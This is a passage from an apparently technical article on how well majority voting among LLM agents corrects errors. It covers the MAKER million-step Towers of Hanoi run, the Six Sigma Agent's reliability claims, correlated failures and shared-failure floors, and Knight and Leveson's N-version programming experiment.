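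A checker that starts with a fresh context might share fewer errors with the worker than an agent that reviews its own work in the same conversation. Anchan and Sen consider this plausible but have not tested it. A test would have to run the same checking prompt on the same outputs, once in a fresh context and once in the worker's conversation. A fresh context adds no information by itself, unlike a check that reopens the web page or runs the code.

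*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits several agents' reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree, which branches where the agents disagree. An auditor model then compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses a branch. The researchers trained the auditor on examples with known answers so that it would not simply favour the branch with the most supporters.

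The experiments used small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks. On average, the auditor was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a majority vote and 55.8% for an ordinary language-model judge. The judge's result shows that reading the agents' reasoning doesn't always improve on counting their answers.

The auditor's advantage was greatest where most agents agreed on a wrong answer but at least one had the right one. A majority vote always fails in these cases. The auditor chose the right answer in 65% of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 82% on harder competition problems. The second figure may come from as few as eleven cases, since 81.82% is nine out of eleven. The average gain over all questions was only 3.2 percentage points. Cases with a wrong majority and a correct minority are uncommon enough to be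 a minority of questions, and the auditor could also overrule a majority that was right. If every agent makes the same mistake, no branch of the tree has the right answer for the auditor to choose.

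## A million-step puzzle solved by voting at every step

Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose among several agents' reasoning on short problems. In a long task, a vote after every step can remove an error before the next agent builds on it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a preprint from the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report that MAKER, their system that votes in this way, made more than a million dependent moves without a mistake.

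The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests by Apple researchers, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate dropped to zero. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that even with the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy declines with the number of moves as it would if small random errors accumulated.

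### One move per agent

In MAKER, each agent makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which go to the next agent.

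Unlike a note in the ledger experiment, the position and the previous move contain everything the next agent needs, so a correct handoff loses no information. Later agents cannot recover from an incorrect handoff because they have no other record of where the disks were.

The system calls the same model several times for each step, and each call answers separately. It discards answers that look suspect and counts the rest as votes. Two votes agree only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The system accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes.

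### The ahead-by-k rule

Suppose every vote goes to one of two answers, and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. The right answer's lead starts at zero, rises by one with each right vote and falls by one with each wrong vote. Voting stops when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players with k coins each bet one coin per round until one has none left.

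Take any sequence of votes that ends in the right decision. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends in the wrong decision, with probability p^w × (1−p)^(w+k). Whatever w is, the sequence with the right outcome is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer is therefore (p/(1−p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. Since one of them eventually wins, the step is right with probability

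1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

The average number of votes is close to k/(2p−1) when the rule is reliable. With p = 99%, a run of 1,048,575 steps has these prospects:

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a step fails | Average votes per step | Chance that the whole run is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 98.9% |

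Each extra vote of lead divides the failure rate by about 99, so it allows a chain 99 times as long. A lead of five would complete 100 million steps as reliably as a lead of four completes a million. More generally, a step's log-loss is about ((1−p)/p)^k. To keep the total over s steps at some small value c, the lead must be about

k = ln(s/c) / ln(p/(1−p)),

which grows only with the logarithm of s. The total number of votes then grows as s ln s, slightly faster than the chain itself.

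The rule is efficient because it adds votes only at steps where workers disagree. With the same 99% accuracy, a fixed majority vote among seven workers at every step would use 70% more votes than requiring a lead of four, yet would complete the run only 70% of the time.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that the logarithm is unavoidable in chains where a wrong step gives no later sign of the error. Without feedback on correctness, any method that samples one stage at a time needs a number of calls proportional to n log(n/δ) to complete n steps with failure probability δ. A perfect check at each step removes the logarithm, because the system can retry until an answer passes. With p = 99%, this takes an average of 1.01 attempts per step instead of 4.08 votes.

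The number of votes needed rises sharply as p approaches one half. To complete a million steps with a probability of 95%, a model with 90% accuracy needs a lead of eight votes at each step, which takes about 10 votes, while a model with 60% accuracy needs a lead of 42, which takes about 210. In *Odds Law*, a single-author preprint, Aksu (2026) proves that when p is below one half, adding votes drives the reliability of a majority vote between two answers towards zero.

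The 34% success rate for a lead of three holds only if the steps fail independently. Their failure rates add up to 108%, so if nothing is known about how the failures coincide, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to almost 100%. With a lead of four, the failure rates add up to only 1.1%, so by Boole's inequality the run fails at most 1.1% of the time, even if the steps don't fail independently. The crucial assumption is then that the votes on the same step are independent.

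### Larger chunks

If each agent made m moves, the system could hold one vote on the whole batch. A batch is right with probability p^m, and two votes agree only if all m moves match. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the right batch competes with a single most likely wrong one, which has probability (1−p)p^(m−1). The odds between these two are the same as for a single move, so the required lead hardly changes. But only a share p^(m−1) of the votes go to either of them, and the system pays for the others too. The number of moves that the agents must generate in total is about

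s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p−1)).

With p = 99% and a fixed lead, batches of 10 moves cost 9% more than single moves, and batches of 100 cost 2.7 times as much. Batches of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much because nearly every attempt contains a mistake and few attempts match.

The formula makes single moves look slightly better than they are. It assumes that cost is proportional to the number of moves, but each call also adds the cost of processing the same instructions, so small batches might be cheaper in practice. The cost rises steeply only once a batch is long enough to contain about one error on average. However, the formula also keeps p constant in longer batches and ignores all but one of the possible wrong answers, and both assumptions favour larger batches.

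### The run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on random steps of the puzzle. Among the OpenAI models tested, o3-mini had the lowest failure rate and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but the researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would complete the whole task for thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models. Even a model that never made a mistake could cost more if its calls were expensive enough. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b would have cost less than GPT-4.1 mini, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable for millions of calls.

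Answers of normal length were wrong about once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, a two-vote lead would complete the puzzle 35% of the time and a three-vote lead 99.9% of the time. The researchers set a target of 95% and used a three-vote lead, which meets that target for any per-step error rate up to 0.36%.

The system needed at least three calls per step, or more than 3.1 million in total, and made every move correctly. After the third vote, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so the remaining votes added relatively few calls. A simpler rule that picks the first answer to get three votes would also have chosen the right move every time.

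This was a single run, and a system with a 35% success rate could also have succeeded once. The vote counts are better evidence for the formula because they come from more than a million separate decisions, although a few steps do not fit it.

### Suspect answers and shared errors

MAKER discards an answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of these answers, the model assumed it could move a disk that had the smallest disk on top of it. It found three possible moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the token limit.

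Suspect answers were too rare to affect the average failure rate much, so discarding them helped mainly on steps where several votes were wrong together. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors at a uniform rate would have produced at most one or two such steps in the whole run. There were many more when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired formatting mistakes with a program. Rejecting badly formatted answers instead of repairing them reduced the number.

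The stricter program also required all 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position. This checks content as well as format, and it is possible only because the puzzle has a fixed set of disks. An orchestrator that receives a list of directors has no predetermined set of names to check it against.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some answers instead put disk 13 on disk 2, which the rules forbid. These answers apparently came from reading the list of disks on disk 2's peg from the wrong end and mistaking disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. They passed the format check because their positions still contained all 20 disks.

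The wrong answers also disagreed about where disk 13 ended up, which split their votes between two positions. The right answer won this three-way vote by three after 18 votes, so 8 to 10 of the votes must have been wrong. If all the wrong votes had named the same position, the right answer would have been at most two votes ahead at that point, and might have been behind. When the researchers drew more samples, the right answer's lead kept growing.

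If the model failed at a uniform rate of 0.1%, even one such step in a million would be practically impossible. Its failure rate in this position must have been near 50%, and Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why.

The researchers had tested for shared errors in advance. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1 mini never failed on the same step twice. This rules out the worst case, in which the average failure rate of 0.1% comes from about 1,000 steps that the model always gets wrong and that no amount of voting could fix. About ten of those steps would have been in the sample. But the sample had only a 1% chance of including any particular one of the million steps, so the test could easily have missed a single step that the model always gets wrong.

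One bad step can decide the outcome of the whole run. Suppose the right answer gets 55% of the votes on one step and a single wrong answer gets the rest. Voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 65% of the time, so the run can't succeed more often than that, even if every other step is perfect. Raising this to 99% requires a lead of 23. If the shares are reversed, requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win, with its chance falling from 35% at a lead of three to 12% at a lead of ten.

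Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, adding noise to it or using different models, but did not test these remedies in the run. They took the first vote on each step at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output, and the others at 0.1, which allows little variation.

### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the ahead-by-3 rule on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which rows of red and blue pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping. With n pieces of each colour, it takes (n+1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy and each agent made one move. OpenAI's o4-mini completed these shares of 50 runs:

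| Pieces per colour | Moves | No voting | Ahead by 3 | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting failed on a puzzle of 195 moves, although MAKER had completed more than a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, because the errors were concentrated on a few steps. The model was nearly always right on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces per colour it failed more than half the time on some others. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the same model's estimated failure rate was at most 8% on every step, based on 25 samples per step. This supports MAKER's assumption for that puzzle.

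The typical mistake in Checkers Jumping was losing one piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspect answers, and they doubt that doing so would catch systematic errors. But a check that counted the pieces, like MAKER's check for all 20 disks, would reject a position with a piece missing. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence about voting alone but weaker evidence about the whole MAKER system.

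Their alternative, shown in the last column of the table, starts by having the model answer several times for a single move, and accepts the answer if all of them agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves in a row from both the current position and the previous one. The system then votes on what these predictions imply for the current move, using only those that match the moves already made.

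Changing the starting point can turn a consistent error into a correct answer. With 15 pieces per colour, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only 50% of the time when it started from that position. It got the same move right 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. However, the method uses many more tokens. With 13 pieces per colour, o4-mini generated about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ahead-by-3 voting.

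GPT-5.2 also sometimes gave the same wrong answer to every single-move request at a step. With 17 pieces per colour, this happened so often that the researchers increased the number of answers per step from 17 to 70.

Systematic errors may be more common in tasks that depend on judgement. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models cast votes on behalf of individual voters. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group.

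### Tasks without a supplied plan

*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's announcement of MAKER, describes the result as executing a known plan. The researchers chose the steps and wrote the strategy, so no orchestrator had to decide how to divide the work. A few lines of ordinary code could also have produced every move, and Pushkin and Abbé cite earlier work in which language models wrote such a program. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reliability over many steps, which a puzzle with known answers makes possible.

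In another version, closer to a delegation hierarchy, agents multiply large numbers and decide how to split the problem. Some agents propose ways to divide a task into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others vote on the proposals. The system repeats this for each part up to a fixed depth. Agents then solve the smallest parts and vote again on each combined answer. All the agents used GPT-4.1 mini. With more votes, the success rate rose to 100% for products of two five-digit numbers and to 95% for six-digit numbers. The agents had to find a plan, but each product still had one exact answer.

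*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) later used voting to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a message into a fixed-length code. One model, the driver, worked through 196 dependent operations and passed the arithmetic to workers that kept no memory between calls. Three samples of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b voted on each operation, with another round if there was a tie. This was accurate enough for the system to complete the computation without an exact calculator. When workers made mistakes, they typically found the correct sum but subtracted the wrong multiple of 2^32. Voting covered only the workers' results, so it could not correct errors in the record kept by the single driver.

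## Majority votes among copies of one model

In the Towers of Hanoi, copies of GPT-4.1 mini rarely made the same mistake on the same move, so voting removed almost all of their errors. *The Six Sigma Agent*, which researchers at the company Lyzr released in January 2026, makes a similar claim for business work such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. The preprint claims to meet the manufacturing standard it is named after, 3.4 defects per million opportunities, with workers that are each wrong 5% of the time.

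### The Six Sigma Agent

The system splits a task into a tree of small actions, each of which starts when the actions it depends on are complete. For each action, a manager agent writes instructions that five agents follow separately at temperature 0.7, which allows moderate variation. Software then groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

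The reliability claim assumes that calls with different random seeds fail independently. At least three of five voters are then wrong with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%.

The results table gives a failure rate of 0.11% for five voters and 3.4 per million when the system can add voters up to 13. An appendix states that these rates follow directly from the binomial formula, so they are calculated rather than observed. For 13 independent voters, however, the formula gives 1.0 per million, and for nine it gives 33 per million, where the table has 80. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 3.4 per million would require about 900,000 actions without a failure, and the researchers do not say how many they ran.

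The rule for adding voters would not produce such a low rate either. Three votes out of five are exactly 60%, so the system accepts a wrong majority of three without adding voters. On a yes-or-no question, its failure rate would stay at 0.12%, or about 1,200 per million. Two worked examples in the preprint follow a different rule and add voters after splits of 3–2 and 4–1. If the system added voters after 3–2 splits but not after 4–1 splits, at least four of the first five voters would still be wrong 30 times per million, and the system would accept their answer.

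The researchers report one observation that bears on independence. The system asked for extra votes on about 11% of actions. Under the stated rule, workers with independent 5% failure rates would trigger extra votes on at most 0.12% of actions. The workers may have been wrong more than 5% of the time, the software may have counted equivalent answers as different, or some actions may have had no single right answer. In one example, the question was whether a security problem was "Critical" or "High".

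### Correlated votes

The calculation is based on the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that jurors choose between two options, vote independently, and are each right with the same probability above one half. The chance that the majority is right then approaches 100% as the jury grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists these conditions and identifies independence as the main concern when people use the theorem to support safety claims about AI. Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in the 1990s. According to the summary in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), majority voting becomes less effective as the correlation rises.

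*The Six Sigma Agent* includes its own analysis of correlated errors. With probability ρ, all voters share a single outcome, which is wrong with probability ε. Otherwise they fail independently. In this common-shock model, the failure correlation between any two voters is exactly ρ, and the vote fails with probability

ρε + (1−ρ)V,

where V is the failure rate of a vote among independent voters. Extra voters reduce V but have no effect on ρε. With ε = 5%, the formula gives these failure rates:

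| Voters | Independent | ρ = 0.08 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.51% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.40% | 1.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.40% | 1.5% |

The 20-step chain described at the start succeeds 36% of the time without voting. Five independent voters at each step would raise that to 98%. If the voters' errors were correlated with ρ = 0.3, five voters would raise it to 73%, and unlimited voters would add only one more percentage point.

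The Lyzr researchers report a correlation of about 0.08 when the voters use models from different companies. By their formula, the failure rate would then be at least 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, which is more than 1,000 times their target of 3.4 per million. They conclude, because of an algebra mistake, that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Since ρε alone must stay below the target, the highest tolerable correlation with 13 voters is about 0.00005.

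### Latent difficulty and the shared-failure floor

Anchan and Sen treat the common shock as a special case of a more general model. Each item has its own failure rate p, which depends on its latent difficulty, and copies of the model fail independently given p. As more copies vote, the majority's failure rate on an item approaches 0% if p is below 50% and 100% if p is above 50%. The shared-failure floor, the failure rate that remains with unlimited voters, is therefore the share of items with p above 50%, plus half the share with p exactly 50%.

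If ε = 5% and ρ = 0.3, a common shock makes every copy fail on 1.5% of items, and only these items contribute to the floor. Every copy succeeds on 28.5% of items, and on the other 70% each copy fails 5% of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, a wrong answer can win with less than half the votes. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a vote among many copies settles on the answer the model gives most often. The floor on the error rate is then the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

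The average failure rate and the correlation do not determine the floor, but they do limit it. The chance that two copies both fail on an item is the average of p², which equals ε² plus the variance of p. The earlier formula for the same chance was ε² + ρε(1−ε), so the variance of p must be ρε(1−ε). An item counts towards the floor only if its p is at least 1/2 − ε above the average. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie that far above an average, gives

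floor ≤ ρε(1−ε) / (ρε(1−ε) + (1/2−ε)²).

Anchan and Sen illustrate the bound with ε = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12. The floor is 0.7% under a common shock and at most 3.1% under any pattern of difficulty. Four patterns with the same ε and ρ have very different prospects:

| Pattern of difficulty | Failure rate, three voters | Failure rate, unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|
| A copy fails 17% of the time on a third of items and never on the rest | 2.5% | 0% |
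| Difficulty follows a bell curve | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Common shock | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| A copy fails just over half the time on 3.1% of items and 4.1% of the time on the rest | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The first pattern would rank last in a test with three voters, although it is the only one that voting can make perfect. The bottom row is less serious in practice than it looks, because when a copy gets an item wrong 51% of the time, a majority vote among a few copies is wrong only about half the time. It would take thousands of votes to make the failure nearly certain.

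The bell-curve row assumes that difficulty is normally distributed. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes the same assumption to derive a floor. Aksu proves that under this assumption any positive correlation leaves a floor above zero.

### Effective voters

People often summarise correlation by converting N voters into a smaller number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

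The variance of the fraction of voters who are wrong is ε(1−ε)(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N for N correlated voters and ε(1−ε)/M for M independent voters. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the formula. With ρ = 0.3, five voters count as 2.3 independent ones, and adding more voters cannot raise the count above 1/ρ, or 3.3. Aksu notes that with a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters count as only about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same kind of count to a panel of different models.

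The formula for the effective number of voters does not give the majority's failure rate. If three independent voters are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.73% of the time. Common-shock voters with the same individual error rate and ρ = 0.3 count as up to 3.3 independent voters, but their majority is wrong at least 1.5% of the time, however many of them vote.

The effective number of voters can also understate how much voting helps. In the earlier mixture of easy items (1% failure) and hard ones (20%), the correlation is about 0.1, so the copies never count as more than about ten independent voters. But both failure rates are below 50%, so the majority's failure rate approaches zero as copies are added. A common shock with the same average failure rate and correlation would leave a floor of 1.0%. The two cases differ because the variance measures only how much the share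 of wrong votes moves around its average, while the majority fails only when that share exceeds one half.

### Common causes in delegated work

Yang and colleagues write that copies of a model agree on wrong answers because they share training data, biases from later training, and cues in the prompt that push them towards the same answer. The researchers call this agreement "confabulation consensus". It can occur even when the copies don't communicate with one another.

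Shared evidence can also lead copies to make the same error. If five subagents all open the same outdated page, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one subagent's answer, even if the model learned nothing false in training.

A faulty brief, like the earlier one that named the wrong share index, can make every copy fail. Suppose this happens in 2% of tasks and copies otherwise fail independently 5% of the time. A majority vote among five copies then fails in 2.1% of tasks, compared with 0.12% if no briefs were faulty. The failure correlation between two copies is 0.28, all of it due to the shared brief. *The Six Sigma Agent* has this weakness because its manager writes one set of instructions per action and gives it to all the voters.

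Most measurements of shared errors leave out those caused by a misleading brief from the orchestrator. Researchers usually give every copy the same correct question from a benchmark, so the results show only how often the model repeats its own mistakes. Errors in a real hierarchy could therefore be more correlated than the benchmark suggests. An orchestrator could write several briefs and compare them, much as MAKER's agents voted on ways to split a multiplication, but that would not help if it had misunderstood the user in the same way each time.

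Shared failures also affect how much the arrangement of voters matters. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who either report to one supervisor or vote in three groups of three, whose leads then vote. If each worker fails independently 5% of the time, the flat vote fails 0.003% of the time and the two-level vote 0.016%, because each lead passes on its group's verdict but not the vote count. Passing on the count would avoid the extra failures.

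Suppose that in 2% of tasks a shared problem raises each worker's failure rate to 60%. The flat vote then fails on 1.47% of all tasks and the two-level vote on 1.45%. The fivefold difference disappears because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared problem.

### How often copies repeat an error

Repeated samples from one model share errors much more often than they would if their errors were independent. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined wrong answers to trivia questions and checked whether three further samples supported them. All three supported the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The numbers are small, but independent errors would almost never agree this often on questions with so many possible answers.

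The proportion is larger on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the distinct questions for every person who ran them, and on 50% for at least one person. Confidence means agreement among the model's own samples. Some of the questions may have had ambiguous or incorrect answer keys, so the true proportions are probably a little lower.

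Rewording a question does not reliably change a wrong consensus. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) altered questions without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or reordering the options. Among items that a model consistently got wrong, 77.7% had the same wrong answer in all three variants, and for paraphrases the figure was 68.5%. These percentages do not apply to all errors, because the items were selected for consistency. Agreement was still informative overall, since the odds of an error were about eight times higher on items with low consistency.

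Agents that act over several steps show a similar pattern. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but not on hard tasks. Of 61 cases of consistent behaviour on hard tasks, 52 were scored as wrong. About 30% of those were right answers in a different form, which leaves roughly 36 real failures. The study counted a task as hard when most models failed it, so a high failure rate was expected, but checking for consistency would not have caught these failures.

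Arbuzov and colleagues are more optimistic. They distinguish slips in reasoning, which differ from one sample to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which recur in every sample. They cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, as evidence that errors on it are closer to independent than identical. The distinction is plausible and would explain why trivia questions produce so many repeated errors. But a large gain shows only that voting can correct the answers to many questions, and the error floor depends on the questions where it can't. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict which kind of error a task will produce.

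*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) explains that two calls per item are enough to measure the correlation. One runs the model twice on questions with known answers and counts how often both calls are wrong. A majority vote of three calls is certain to be more accurate than a single call if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. This holds when the correlation is below 0.47 for an error rate of ε = 5%, and below 0.17 for ε = 40%.

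Liu tested three small models on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence answers a question. Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate on both but gained almost nothing from voting. At temperature 0.2, two calls to the model disagreed on only about 0.6% of items in the second task. A three-way vote can change accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate, or about 0.3 percentage points here.

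### Changing the temperature or the prompt

Raising the temperature reduces correlation. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports a fall from 0.42 to 0.18 but doesn't explain how the researchers measured it. In Liu's tests, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered the correlation, and taking five votes went from reducing accuracy by 0.06 percentage points to increasing it by 2.57. But the accuracy of a single call also fell, so part of that gain may only have restored accuracy lost at the higher temperature.

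Suppose that a model is always wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and always right on the others, so that the correlation ρ between its copies' errors is 1. Now add enough randomness to reverse each answer 10% of the time. The failure rate of a single call rises from 5% to 14%, and the correlation falls to 0.25. A majority vote among many copies brings the failure rate back to 5%, but this nine-point drop only removes the errors that the randomness added, and the vote is still wrong on the original 5% of questions. To lower the failure rate below 5%, a change must make the right answer the most common one on some of those questions.

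A majority vote among copies of one model could correct more errors if different prompts led the copies to make different kinds of mistakes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three prompts with one model to identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. The prompts, which supplied different examples and context, had accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%, and a majority vote reached 87.7%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have reached 94.3%, so it achieved about an eighth of the gain over the best prompt that independent errors would have given. Between 24% and 30% of each prompt's errors were unique to it.

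Giving copies different strategies, as an orchestrator might assign roles, did not help in a mathematics competition. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b eight times on each of 50 olympiad-level problems and took a weighted vote. With one prompt for all eight attempts, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs. Mixing in prompts that told the model to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem gave scores of 40, 40 and 38.

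Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes the results worse, but most of these scores come from single runs and the baseline had a standard deviation of 1.7, so the evidence shows neither a clear gain nor a clear harm. Each alternative strategy scored between 36 and 39 when used alone, so weaker attempts may have offset any benefit from more varied errors.

Nitarach also reports a negative correlation between attempts, which would leave nothing for diverse prompts to reduce, but this result is an artefact of the estimation method. The method estimates the correlation separately for each problem, from the same N attempts that supply the success rate, so the formula gives −1/(N−1) whatever the answers were, or −0.14 for eight attempts. Estimating the correlation requires comparing across problems, as Liu's method does.

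Giving more weight to confident answers does not seem to help either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of doing so on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 280 combinations did better than a plain majority vote.

### More samples or longer reasoning

The tokens for five attempts could instead be used for one attempt five times as long. Anchan and Sen compare the two options using the same total number of tokens. As that budget grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the shared-failure floor, while the single agent's failure rate approaches the share of items it still gets wrong once more thinking no longer helps. With a large enough budget, the option with the lower floor fails less often.

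In their example, a single short attempt fails 16.1% of the time, and unlimited thinking reduces this to 8%. Under a common shock, the vote's minimum failure rate is lower than that of unlimited thinking if ρ is below 0.08/0.161, or about 0.5. With a budget equal to five short attempts, one long attempt fails 8.1% of the time, while a vote among five short attempts fails 5.8% of the time if ρ = 0.2 and 9.7% if ρ = 0.5. These figures are calculated from an assumed thinking curve, not measured.

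With ε = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, the vote's floor, the error rate that remains however many copies vote, is at most 3.1%. This bound doesn't assume a common shock. With enough copies, voting is therefore more accurate than longer thinking if longer thinking would leave more than 3.1% of answers wrong.

The two floors are separate quantities in the theorem, but some of the same items probably contribute to both. An agent that lacks a fact and can't look it up will fail however long it thinks, and short attempts will usually fail too. Voting's advantage is clearest when a long attempt fails through random slips that other attempts would not repeat.

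*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* gives some evidence on how reasoning and majority voting interact, comparing models with and without a chain of reasoning on 74,944 samples with the same prompts and settings. When a model reasoned, its remaining errors more often fell on the same wrong answer, which makes them harder to outvote. But reasoning also cut the number of problems the model got wrong by a factor of 2.7. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help three times as much without reasoning, but the model without it had more errors to correct, so the larger gain is not a reason to skip reasoning.

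Nitarach's competition had a fixed limit of five hours on one processor, so extra attempts left less time for each. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31 problems over three runs with eight attempts per problem, and 26 in a single run with 32 attempts per problem. The accuracy of a single attempt fell from 61% to 52%. The size of the drop in problems solved is uncertain, because the three eight-attempt runs ranged from 28 to 35 and the 32-attempt run was not repeated.

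The competition's organisers found that gpt-oss-120b had the right answer in at least one of 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, while the vote of eight solved 39.3 on average. On some of the problems the vote missed, the right answer was probably present but in the minority. A checker that could recognise it would help more than further votes from the same model.

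## Do separately built programs and models fail independently?

Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to use workers built by different people. Software engineers have tried this since the late 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run on the same input, and a vote picks the output. The Airbus A310 airliner used a two-program variant to control its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if the outputs differed too much. Reliability estimates for such systems often assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

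### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. It failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

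Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 1% of the tests, and the average failure rate was 0.07%, or 702 per million. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when less than one such test would have been expected if the failures were independent.

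Programs from different universities also failed together, so similar teaching at one university does not explain the result. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from California, failed on all 323 as well. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. But shared mistakes did not always cause joint failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This caused between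 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three of the programs failed 37 times per million tests on average, 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million. A majority vote among all 27 would have been right on all million tests, because no more than eight programs failed on any one of them. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*.

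### The dispute over the experiment

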